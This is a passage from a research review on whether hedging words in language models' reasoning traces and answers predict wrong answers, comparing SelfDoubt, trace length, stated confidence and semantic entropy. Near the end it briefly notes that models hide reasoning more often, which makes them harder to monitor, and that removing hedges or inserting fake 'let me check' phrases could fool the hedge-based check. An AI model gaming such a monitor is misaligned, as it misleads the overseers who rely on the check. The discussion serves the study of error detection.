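Most of this research uses mathematics and puzzles, but in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied how models label teaching. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro read transcripts of school mathematics lessons, labeled what the teacher was doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing for a reason, and briefly justified each label. The analysis covered 30,300 justified labels, which were checked against labels by trained educators.

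The February 2026 preprint and the paper in that June's Educational Data Mining conference proceedings report the same study, so they count as one piece of evidence. In the published version, Ahtisham and colleagues add that labels from the same transcript never appeared in both the training and the test data, which rules out one form of leakage.

Tentative words such as "might", "could" and "possibly" were more frequent in the justifications of wrong labels (p < 0.001), by a factor of five according to the abstract. This is the largest ratio in any of these studies, but it doesn't show how many errors could be detected by looking for hedges. If 1% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones had a hedge in their justifications, the ratio would be five, but 95% of the errors would have no hedge.

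The paper's main example also shows that counting hedging words without considering their context can be misleading. In one justification of a wrong label, Gemini wrote that the teacher was "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". The word "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom, and the sentence expresses no doubt about the label, but Ahtisham and colleagues treat the word as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

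A classifier that read the justifications could tell whether a label was right or wrong 81% of the time, with an F1 of 0.83. The published figures imply that always guessing the larger class would have been correct only about 54% of the time. Hedges may have contributed little to this result. The classifier used up to 3,227 different words and, for example, associated "verbatim" with correct labels for restating and "clarify" with wrong ones. Before training it, Ahtisham and colleagues removed stop words, which are very common words that programs often ignore. Some standard lists of these include "might", "could" and "perhaps".

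The texts were also short explanations of a label rather than reasoning traces. The models wrote them only when they labeled a teaching move as present, so the study covers false alarms but not missed moves.

In reasoning about patient records, the words typical of wrong answers were mostly not hedges. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, such as finding diagnoses in hospital notes. It compared word frequencies in the reasoning behind right and wrong answers, leaving out any word that also appeared in the patient's text. The reasoning behind wrong answers used more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, and fewer names of diseases and treatments.

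The likely reason is that the models struggle with measurements and medical shorthand, so these words mark the kind of task on which they fail, much as "positions" does in Omni-MATH. The ranking doesn't prove that hedging was equally common in right and wrong traces, because Wu and colleagues looked for the most distinctive words and removed stop words. A modest difference in the use of "possibly" could easily go unnoticed.

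Results also differ between models. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer 21,500 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, science and everyday reading. For each model, they used regression to estimate how strongly words and phrases in its reasoning were associated with correct answers. In Nvidia's Nemotron, "alternatively" and "perhaps" had clearly negative weights (−7.21 and −3.25), but "maybe" had a weight near zero (−0.04). "Perhaps" also had a negative weight (−2.17) in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

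In two other models, a distilled Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4, the regression gave zero weight to every listed word, including "perhaps" for Qwen and "maybe" for Phi-4. These zeros may therefore reflect the settings of the regression rather than the models' use of hedges. Ozaki and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. The same phrase often went with a higher probability in one model and a lower one in another.

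### Trace length as a rival predictor

If a trace's length predicts errors as well as its hedges do, a list of hedges may not be worth the trouble, since a program can count words without one. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that on Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by 6.2% for every additional 1,000 words in DeepSeek-R1's traces and by 3% in Claude's. On the exam, length made no visible difference to accuracy.

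*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that the AUROC of output length was between 0.84 and 0.93 for eight models on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. It reached 0.965 on another set of competition problems. These figures are far above the 0.54 to 0.65 estimated for hedging rates on Omni-MATH and the exam, though the models and questions were different.

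The strength of the signal varies a great deal with the task. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times longer than the median right one on four benchmarks, though the lengths overlapped widely. For models that answer questions about images, *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.69. The relation reversed in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), where longer traces went with slightly better results in most of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the quarter of texts with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. This may be because the task was to extract many causal links from a document, and a thorough search takes more words.

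Part of the link between longer reasoning and wrong answers comes from difficulty, since models write more about hard questions and get more of them wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the same clinical questions without written reasoning. Even then, the models were less accurate on the questions that had produced long traces, although the drop was smaller than with written reasoning.

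Difficulty doesn't fully explain why wrong responses are longer. In an experiment described in *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted 150 mathematics problems ten times each. On problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, its wrong responses were longer than its correct ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. A model that hasn't found a working approach may keep trying others until it stops or reaches its token limit.

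The distinction between these two effects also explains why two findings about length appear to conflict. On MATH-500, length predicted errors as well for ordinary models as for reasoning models, with average AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.872. Yet Wang and colleagues found that right and wrong responses differed clearly in length for reasoning models but little for most ordinary models. The AUROCs come from comparing answers to different questions, so difficulty can produce them, whereas Wang and colleagues compared answers to the same question, where only the course of the reasoning differs.

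Length also has a practical weakness, because a threshold that works on one benchmark may fail on another. When *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* applied length scores fitted on one benchmark to others, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22, the largest loss of any signal in the study. The 25 warning words transferred better between Omni-MATH and the exam, but they were selected using both benchmarks, which inflates that result.

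The H-ARC result is the best evidence that hedges help predict wrong answers beyond what length alone predicts. Wrong traces contained more hedging than correct traces of the same length, but the result comes from one type of puzzle.

### The size of the link

In the studies that counted hedges as a group, wrong answers followed reasoning with more hedges on average. This was true for competition mathematics, visual puzzles and labeling classroom talk. Comparisons between answers to the same question show that difficult subjects alone can't explain this difference. The pattern is less consistent for individual words and models. For example, "maybe" had a near-zero weight in Nemotron.

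Where the studies allow an estimate, the link between hedging and wrong answers is weak to moderate. The hedging rate gives an AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.65, and the five-word rule gives 0.61 to 0.65. Most of those five words aren't hedges, though, and the way they were selected probably inflates the result. No study here supports the idea that hedges alone can reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

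Out of 1,000 Omni-MATH answers, about 292 would be wrong at the two models' average accuracy. At the published hit and false alarm rates, the five-word rule would flag 398 answers, of which 45% would be wrong, compared with 19% of the unflagged ones. Checking the flagged answers first would therefore find errors more than twice as quickly as checking the others, but a user would also have to reread 219 correct answers, and the rule would miss 113 wrong ones.

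## Reasoning with no hedges, and doubt followed by checking

A hedging rate treats a doubt that the model goes on to settle the same as one that it leaves open. SelfDoubt, the method for which Pandey and colleagues built a dictionary of hedges and checking phrases for each model, tries to tell the two apart. For a trace with h hedges and v checking phrases, such as "let me check" or "verify", it computes

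ratio = h / (v + 1)

A higher ratio means more unresolved doubt. Six hedges and two checking phrases give 6/(2 + 1) = 2, while six hedges and eleven checking phrases give 6/(11 + 1) = 0.5. The added 1 prevents division by zero when a trace has no checking phrases.

Because of the division, the ratio depends less on length than a raw count of hedges does. If the trace with six hedges and two checking phrases becomes three times as long in the same style, its hedges rise from 6 to 18, but its ratio rises only from 2 to 2.6. However, the ratio counts only checking phrases, so a check made without one doesn't lower it. The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 has four hedges and no checking phrases, so its ratio is 4, even though the model corrected itself twice.

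Pandey and colleagues add the ratio to the model's stated confidence. Since one is a small number and the other a percentage, they first convert each to standard deviations from its average:

score = (mean ratio − ratio) / SD of ratios + (confidence − mean confidence) / SD of confidences

Suppose a model's ratios average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trace with a ratio of 2 and a stated confidence of 92% scores −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. A trace with a ratio of 0.5 and the same confidence scores 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. The two parts have equal weight, and the score can be computed without knowing which answers are right.

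### Traces without a single hedge

Pandey and colleagues gave seven models the same 798 questions. The set had 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 300 questions across many academic subjects from MMLU-Pro, and 300 reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). This produced 5,455 usable traces, which were full reasoning traces for four models and thought summaries for the other three.

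Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedge, and 96.1% of those led to a correct answer. This result doesn't depend on the counts of checking phrases, because a trace with no hedges has a ratio of 0 however many checks it contains. The last two columns below show each model's AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Text | Hedge-free traces | Correct among these | AUROC, ratio | AUROC, stated confidence |
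|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | full | 4.3% | 90.3% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | full | 9.7% | 96.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT OSS 20B | full | 30.2% | 96.1% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT OSS 120B | full | 25.7% | 96.6% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | summary | 53.3% | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | summary | 50.9% | 94.8% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | summary | 0.9% | 57.1% | 0.66 | 0.59 |

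Six of the seven models got at least 90% of their hedge-free answers right. The exception is Gemini, which had only seven hedge-free traces and got four right. Across models, the share of traces without hedges varies far more than the accuracy of those traces. The rule "trust it if there are no hedges" would cover half of Claude's answers and one in 23 of Qwen3 4B's.

### How much the 96% means

The models answered about 80% of all the questions correctly, so the 96.1% accuracy of traces without hedges is a gain of about 16 points. The same totals imply that traces with at least one hedge were right about 75% of the time. A hedge occurred in about 95% of the wrong traces but also in about 70% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.63 when the presence of a hedge is used as a yes/no flag for wrong answers. A hedge is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, even though a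 trace without any is very likely to be right.

Pooling the models probably makes the rule look better than it is. Claude and Grok produced 60% of the hedge-free traces but only 29% of all traces. If these two are more accurate than the other five, some of the 16 points are due to which model answered rather than what it wrote.

A gain of this size is also not very unusual, because when 80% of the answers are right, any score that ranks them moderately well will be very accurate in the quarter it ranks highest. Stated confidence has an average AUROC of 0.745. For a score with that AUROC, about 94% of the top quarter would be correct if scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves with the same spread. The hedge-free quarter was only about two points more accurate.

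The chance that a trace contains no hedges also depends on its length. Suppose every sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, whether the answer is right or wrong. A trace of 10 sentences then has a 60% chance of containing none, and a trace of 100 sentences has less than a 1% chance. The absence of hedges would therefore partly indicate that a trace is short, and models tend to write short traces on questions that are easy for them.

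Hedge-free traces may come from easy questions. One hint is that GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are written to be hard even for graduates, accounts for 25% of all traces but only 6 of the 54 hedge-free traces with a wrong answer. This is most likely because few GPQA traces were hedge-free.

To rule out question difficulty, a study would have to compare hedged and hedge-free traces on the same question. Wang's H-ARC result comes close. The estimated difference was larger on Cortes, the other task in that study, at 0.82 markers per 1,000 characters, but its 95% interval includes zero (−0.82 to 2.45). Neither estimate covers traces with no hedges.

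The cause may not matter to a user who only wants to know which answers to trust, since an easy question is a good reason to trust the answer. It does matter to someone who wants to apply the rule to a new set of questions, or to conclude that the model detects its own mistakes.

### The audit that raised 96.1% to 99.4%

Pandey and colleagues reread the 54 hedge-free traces whose answers the benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed 30 of these marks to problems with the grading or the answer key. In one case, the model chose "period" and the key had "row number on periodic table", which mean the same thing. In others, the grader rejected "false" because the key had "False". They judged another 16 questions ambiguous, which left 8 real errors in 1,384 traces, an accuracy of 99.4%. Counting all the ambiguous cases as errors lowers the accuracy to 98.3%.

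One person did the audit, but a bigger problem is that it was one-sided. Nobody reread the 1,330 hedge-free answers marked correct, some of which could match a faulty key, or the roughly 1,000 hedged answers marked wrong. If a fifth of those hedged answers were also grading mistakes, the accuracy of hedged traces would rise from 75% to 80%. The 99.4% is a corrected figure, and there is no other corrected figure to compare it with, so the fair comparison remains 96.1% with about 80%. Pandey and colleagues also treat the raw figure as the main result.

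The models stated an average confidence of 97.8% on the eight genuine errors, so checking stated confidence would not have caught them either. Three of the eight came from a single BBH task, completing a sequence of brackets. If the 300 BBH questions were spread evenly over its 27 tasks, this task supplied only about 80 of the 5,455 traces. It is also one of the few tasks that require a typed answer instead of a choice among options.

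### Against stated confidence, length and repeated sampling

The next table shows the average AUROC over all 21 runs, where each run is one model on one benchmark. "Repeated sampling" refers to the semantic entropy method.

| Score | All runs | Full traces | Thought summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
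| Ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The ratio scored 0.751, well above the 0.54 to 0.65 estimated for hedging rates on Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam. The checking phrases may explain some of the gap, but the models, questions and word lists also differ. Pandey and colleagues don't report how well a count of hedges alone would have done on their traces, so we can't tell how much dividing by checks adds.

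The ratio also has a slightly higher average AUROC than stated confidence, but stated confidence did better in 13 of the 21 runs. The runs where the ratio did better all came from Gemini and the two Qwen models, whose stated confidence predicted errors poorly. For Claude and GPT OSS 120B, where stated confidence worked best, adding the ratio changed the average AUROC by no more than 0.004. For Qwen3 4B, the ratio alone did better than the two combined. Counting hedges therefore seems most useful for models whose stated confidence is unreliable.

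Semantic entropy needs no hedges at all. The model answers the same question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. SelfDoubt had the higher AUROC in 17 of the 21 runs (p = 0.001), at about a tenth of the cost. One handicap of semantic entropy is that every question with ten identical answers gets the same score of 0, so the method can't rank those questions. On benchmarks where models are right 80% of the time, there are probably many of them.

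The two methods tied at 0.899 on a second measure, the average accuracy as a user accepts more and more answers, starting with those that score highest. SelfDoubt's figure relies on averages and standard deviations from the test traces themselves, which a user wouldn't have. It falls to 0.894 when those values are estimated from 90 traces per model.

The method that came closest to SelfDoubt combines trace length with stated confidence, and is much simpler and needs no dictionary. SelfDoubt scored higher in only 12 of 21 runs, by an average of 0.014 (p = 0.15). It scored higher in 9 of 12 runs on full traces (p = 0.03), but lower in 6 of 9 on thought summaries. These p-values are probably too low because the runs reuse the same 798 questions and so aren't independent.

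SelfDoubt's lead over length also depends on the choice of seed words. Pandey and colleagues compared nine sets of seeds on the test results and kept the best. With the other eight, the lead would have been between 0.003 and 0.011.

On the second measure, SelfDoubt beat length plus stated confidence by an average of 0.020, but much of that lead comes from one questionable number. For Gemini on BBH, length plus stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.770 but scores only 0.371 on the second measure. Stated confidence alone scores 0.634, even though it was close to guessing on that run. A better ranking of the same answers should not score so much lower, so the 0.371 looks like a mistake, perhaps from a reversed ranking. Replacing it with 0.634 would cut SelfDoubt's average lead to about 0.007.

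SelfDoubt's dictionaries transfer well. When Pandey and colleagues built them from traces on another reasoning benchmark, MuSR, the combined AUROC fell by 0.04 for Gemini and by less than 0.01 for every other model. By contrast, length lost more than any other signal on unfamiliar benchmarks in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*.

### Is stated confidence a reading of the trace?

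The ratio and stated confidence may carry some of the same information, because the percentage a model states partly reflects what it has just written. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this on 270 questions with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56 when it answered without reasoning and 0.80 when it used a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

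The model also answered more questions correctly after reasoning, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement in AUROC. On questions that required just recalling a fact, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy reached 0.89 on these questions with a similar number of tokens.

Podolak and Verma then had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the traces and predict the final answer. They used the spread of its predictions as a measure of doubt. For long traces, this measure detected errors about as well as the first model's own stated confidence (0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that the first model's percentage summarizes the alternatives in the trace, and that the model has no separate estimate of its own uncertainty to report.

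That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful, and GPT-4o-mini may have been able to answer some of the questions without the trace. It could also use anything in the trace, such as the number of candidate answers in it, not just the hedges. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a trace contains most of what is needed to judge an answer. Counting hedges in these traces would be misleading, though, because Podolak and Verma made the model reason longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

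### When to answer and when to defer

Pandey and colleagues turn SelfDoubt into a rule for deciding which answers to accept. A program accepts any answer whose trace has no hedges. It accepts any other answer whose combined score is at least 0, meaning the evidence is no worse than average for that model, and defers the rest, for example to a person. The rule about hedge-free traces applies only to models with at least four such traces in the sample of 90, which excludes Gemini.

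The program accepted 70.7% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right, 9.2 percentage points more than without deferral. The published rates work out to the following numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Decision | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept because there are no hedges | 252 | 9 | 4% |
| Accept because of the score | 455 | 64 | 14% |
| Defer | 293 | 122 | 42% |

A person who reviewed the deferred answers would see 122 of the 195 errors, about twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. They would also review 171 correct answers. The other 73 errors, most of them in traces with hedges, would go unreviewed.

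Much of the second step's predictive power comes from stated confidence. Among traces with at least one hedge, the ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.698, lower than stated confidence (0.718) or semantic entropy (0.725). The combination reached 0.757. Once a trace is known to contain some doubt, the amount of doubt therefore adds relatively little information about whether the answer is wrong.

A user can raise the threshold above 0 to accept fewer answers with fewer errors, or lower it to accept more. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An error rate of 14% might be acceptable for sorting documents but far too high for medical advice.

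### What thought summaries do to the signal

No hedges appeared in 35.4% of thought summaries, twice the 17.7% for full traces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. A hedge count for Claude therefore partly measures the summarizing model's style.

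Some of the signal remains in summarized reasoning. When Claude's summaries contained no hedges, its answers were correct 98.1% of the time, the highest figure for any model. But the ratio's average AUROC was lower on summaries than on full traces (0.729 against 0.767), and length combined with stated confidence did better than SelfDoubt on summaries.

Gemini doesn't fit the pattern, because Google also provides summaries but fewer than 1% of Gemini's had no hedges. The shortage of candidate phrases in these summaries can't fully explain this, since a dictionary with few hedges should make more traces appear hedge-free. Gemini also had the lowest hedging threshold of the seven models, 0.05, so its dictionary could include phrases only slightly closer in meaning to doubt than to checking. If one of these phrases is common in Gemini's summaries, nearly every summary will be counted as containing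 a hedge. The spread from 53.3% to 0.9% may reflect differences in summaries and dictionaries more than differences in how often each model expresses doubt.

Newer Claude models return no thinking text by default, although developers can request a summary. A program that searched the empty text for hedges would find none and could accept every answer. Claude may also skip thinking on simple requests, again leaving no text to search. The length of the reasoning is easier to recover from billing, because Anthropic charges for all of the reasoning even when it hides the text.

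The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text to check for hedging words.

### Typed answers and changes of style

Every question in the study was multiple choice, except in a few BBH tasks. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so some hedged traces reach the correct answer by luck. Luck matters less when the model has to write a proof, a program or an essay, so hedges might predict errors better there. But such answers can also be partly right, and a hedge may concern a detail that doesn't affect the rest. Pandey and colleagues list free-form tasks as untested.

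Pandey and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the style of the reasoning changes. An instruction to avoid words like "maybe" could remove every hedge from a trace without improving the answer, and the program would then accept that answer. Adding "let me check" nine times to a trace with six hedges and two checks would lower its ratio from 2 to 0.5, even if the model checked nothing. The original abstract nevertheless called SelfDoubt "production-ready". The version listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls it a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic".

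## Hedges in the answer the user sees

Most users read only the final answer, so doubt in a reasoning trace helps them only if some of it also appears in that answer. In the most detailed test of hedging in answers, Sadi and colleagues collected short factual answers from five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and coded how sure each answer sounded.

The 142 questions came from existing benchmarks. Seventy-eight covered general knowledge, and the other 64 covered medicine, law and popular misconceptions. Sadi and colleagues put each question to the models twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, they shortened a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer is the same for both versions.

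Two authors coded each answer as hedged, assertive or in between. The in-between class included both plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally". "Likely" is on all three of the word lists compared earlier, so some answers that count as unhedged here would count as hedged in other studies.

### Wrong answers without a warning

The models attempted an answer 1,169 times, and the published percentages imply these counts:

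| Wording | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedges appeared in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56, near the bottom of the range estimated for hedging rates in traces.

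The link between hedges in the answer and errors is weak but probably real. After adjusting for differences between questions and between language models, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times higher in wrong answers (95% interval 1.53 to 3.93). Assertive wording did not predict right answers. It occurred in only 2.1% of wrong answers, and the published AUROC implies that it was no more common in right ones.

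| Model | Errors, full question | Errors, detail missing | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

Gemma 4 hedged in about 39% of its wrong answers, twice the share for Gemma 3, an earlier model from the same developer. This could mean that Gemma 4 is better at marking its errors, or just that it hedges more in all its answers. Telling these apart would require each model's hedging rate in right answers, which the paper doesn't give.

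### What happens when a question lacks a detail

Without the key detail, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Sadi and colleagues conclude that readers can't tell from an answer's wording whether it is a guess.

That conclusion is tentative, because each group had only about 250 wrong answers and, by a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a rise of up to 12 points. Hedging also doubled in right answers, from 8.2% to 16.4%. Overall, the models hedged more when a detail was missing, in about 22% of replies to incomplete questions compared with about 14% of replies to full ones. But the increase was at least as large when the guess was right as when it was wrong, so hedging was no better at picking out the errors.

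The hedging figures also leave out the most common sign of doubt, which was asking for the missing detail or declining to answer. The models did this on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. If these replies are counted along with hedged answers, the models signaled doubt on about 48% of the incomplete questions and 15% of the full ones.

Of the 471 answers the models gave to incomplete questions, only 27 named the assumed person or thing or mentioned the missing context. Sadi and colleagues relate this to evaluations that give no credit for abstaining.

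### Conditions and coding

Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off for the two Gemma models and set it to the lowest available level for the other three. The results therefore apply to answers written with little or no reasoning, and longer reasoning might change how often the models hedge. The researchers also told the models to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedges.

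When two raters coded the same answers for hedges, their agreement was at first low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again, they agreed on all 359 answers. This jump suggests that they had settled on a nearly mechanical rule. Such a rule makes the coding easier to repeat, but it could still miss some expressions of doubt.

An audit also found that both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Because they made the same mistake, measuring their agreement could not reveal it. Sadi and colleagues moved 247 such replies to a separate category, and the new figures replace those in an earlier preprint. These replies often contain phrases like "I'm not sure", so counting them as wrong could have made wrong answers look more hedged than they were.

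Another 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Even on the full versions of these questions, the models got 92% of their attempts wrong. The paper recalculates the error rates without these questions but does not recalculate the hedging figures.

### Asking a model to hedge

A model's hedges predict its errors better when it is instructed to hedge. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, gave models factual questions either alone or with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They trained a small model on human ratings to score how confident each answer sounds, rather than sorting answers into classes. The table shows the AUROC of these scores for the three models they tested on all three benchmarks.

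| Model | Instruction to hedge | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | no | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The instruction raised AUROC for all ten models tested on SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions. The average rose from 0.56 to 0.68, with gains ranging from 0.02 for GPT-5 to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.

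The first of these averages matches the 0.56 of Sadi and colleagues, but the two measure slightly different things. Tao and colleagues gave a confidence of zero to replies such as "I don't know", whereas Sadi and colleagues left them out. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models declining more questions rather than hedging their answers better.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared wording with the model's internal confidence instead of the answer key. They estimated internal confidence from the agreement among repeated answers, and had another model rate how decisive each claim sounded. A claim's score is

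1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

and the overall score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence. A model that always sounds completely sure gets 0.5, because its average distance from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many gave highly decisive answers even when they were very unsure. The best of several simple prompts raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. This range is somewhat flattering, since it uses whichever prompt scored highest for each model and dataset.

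### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A user could still learn what a model's "probably" means if it always went with about the same chance of being right, even if people use the word differently. Liu, Zong and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), using seven models and seven question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They prompted the models to include exactly one confidence marker, either a hedge or a booster, in each answer.

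One study gave each marker of confidence, such as "fairly certain", a value equal to the share of answers containing it that were correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 are correct, the value of "fairly certain" is 75%. The study then tested how well these values predicted accuracy on new questions. The average error was 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset and 17.7 points when they came from a different one.

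Markers with no meaning could match the first figure. Suppose a model gets 70% of a dataset right and places its markers at random. Each common marker will have a value of about 70%, which will predict accuracy on the rest of the dataset almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues compare the 8.2 points with an error of 16.6 points for stated confidence, but the comparison is unfair because only the marker values had been fitted to each dataset's difficulty.

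Difficulty also explains much of the larger error across datasets, which is another case of the base-rate problem. A marker's value rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. If "fairly certain" reliably meant 75%, a model facing harder questions would use the phrase less often, and answers marked with it would still be right 75% of the time. Instead, the models seem to have kept using their markers on harder datasets, where the marked answers were right less often.

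The order of the markers varied widely between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A change in difficulty alone need not change the order, since answers marked "almost certain" could still be right more often than answers marked "possibly" on a hard dataset. Even within mathematics, the order on easy school problems had a correlation of only 0.38 with the order on harder problems for one model and 0.26 for another.

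Chance accounts for some of this instability. The analysis included any marker with at least ten uses, and a value based on only ten answers is uncertain by about 23 points in either direction. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a minimum of 100 uses. The rank correlation stayed at 0.21, and a marker's value still varied by 24% of its average from one dataset to another. But the variation among markers within one dataset fell from 20% to 12%. With chance reduced, accuracy varied about twice as much between datasets as between markers.

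Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that few markers had accuracies near zero. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset included a marker with an accuracy below 10%. But three of the datasets used yes/no questions, on which pure guesses are right half the time, so even a marker of complete doubt should have an accuracy of about 50% there.

### Accuracy and internal confidence

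A hedge might track the model's own confidence even if it doesn't track accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge, but no more than once per sentence, and turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

For each answer, the model produced 20 more answers to the same question. Another model judged whether each of these supported a given sentence in the original answer (1 point), contradicted it (0 points) or didn't address it (half a point). The sentence's internal confidence is the average of these scores. If 14 answers support it, 4 contradict it and 2 don't address it, its internal confidence is (14 + 1)/20 = 0.75. A marker's value is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it.

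A model's internal confidence can differ sharply from its accuracy. Suppose a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it in all 20 extra answers. Its internal confidence is 1, but its accuracy is 0. If it adds "certainly", the word correctly reflects the model's confidence but misleads the user. A model could therefore use every marker consistently and still give little warning of its errors.

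In practice, the values based on internal confidence were also unstable. The table shows some of them for Qwen3-32B.

| Marker | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

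Internal confidence was much higher for answers with "possibly" on the science questions of SciQ than for answers with "probably" on SimpleQA. Within SimpleQA, it was higher even for "might" than for "probably". A reader therefore can't infer from one of these words how sure the model is without knowing what kind of question it was answering.

The next table compares the two studies. The figures for Liu and Cohan are simple averages of the published scores for their 13 models. The two studies calculate prediction error differently, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable.

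| Measure | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Cohan |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, same dataset | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Prediction error, different dataset | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Variation of one marker across datasets | 23% | 24% |
| Variation among markers within a dataset | 20% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between datasets | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The rank correlation is the only large difference. It suggests that a model's markers stay in a fairly steady order when ranked by internal confidence, even though their order by accuracy changes. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and much of the consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the average dropped from 0.73 to 0.39, with Qwen3-32B falling from 0.88 to 0.27.

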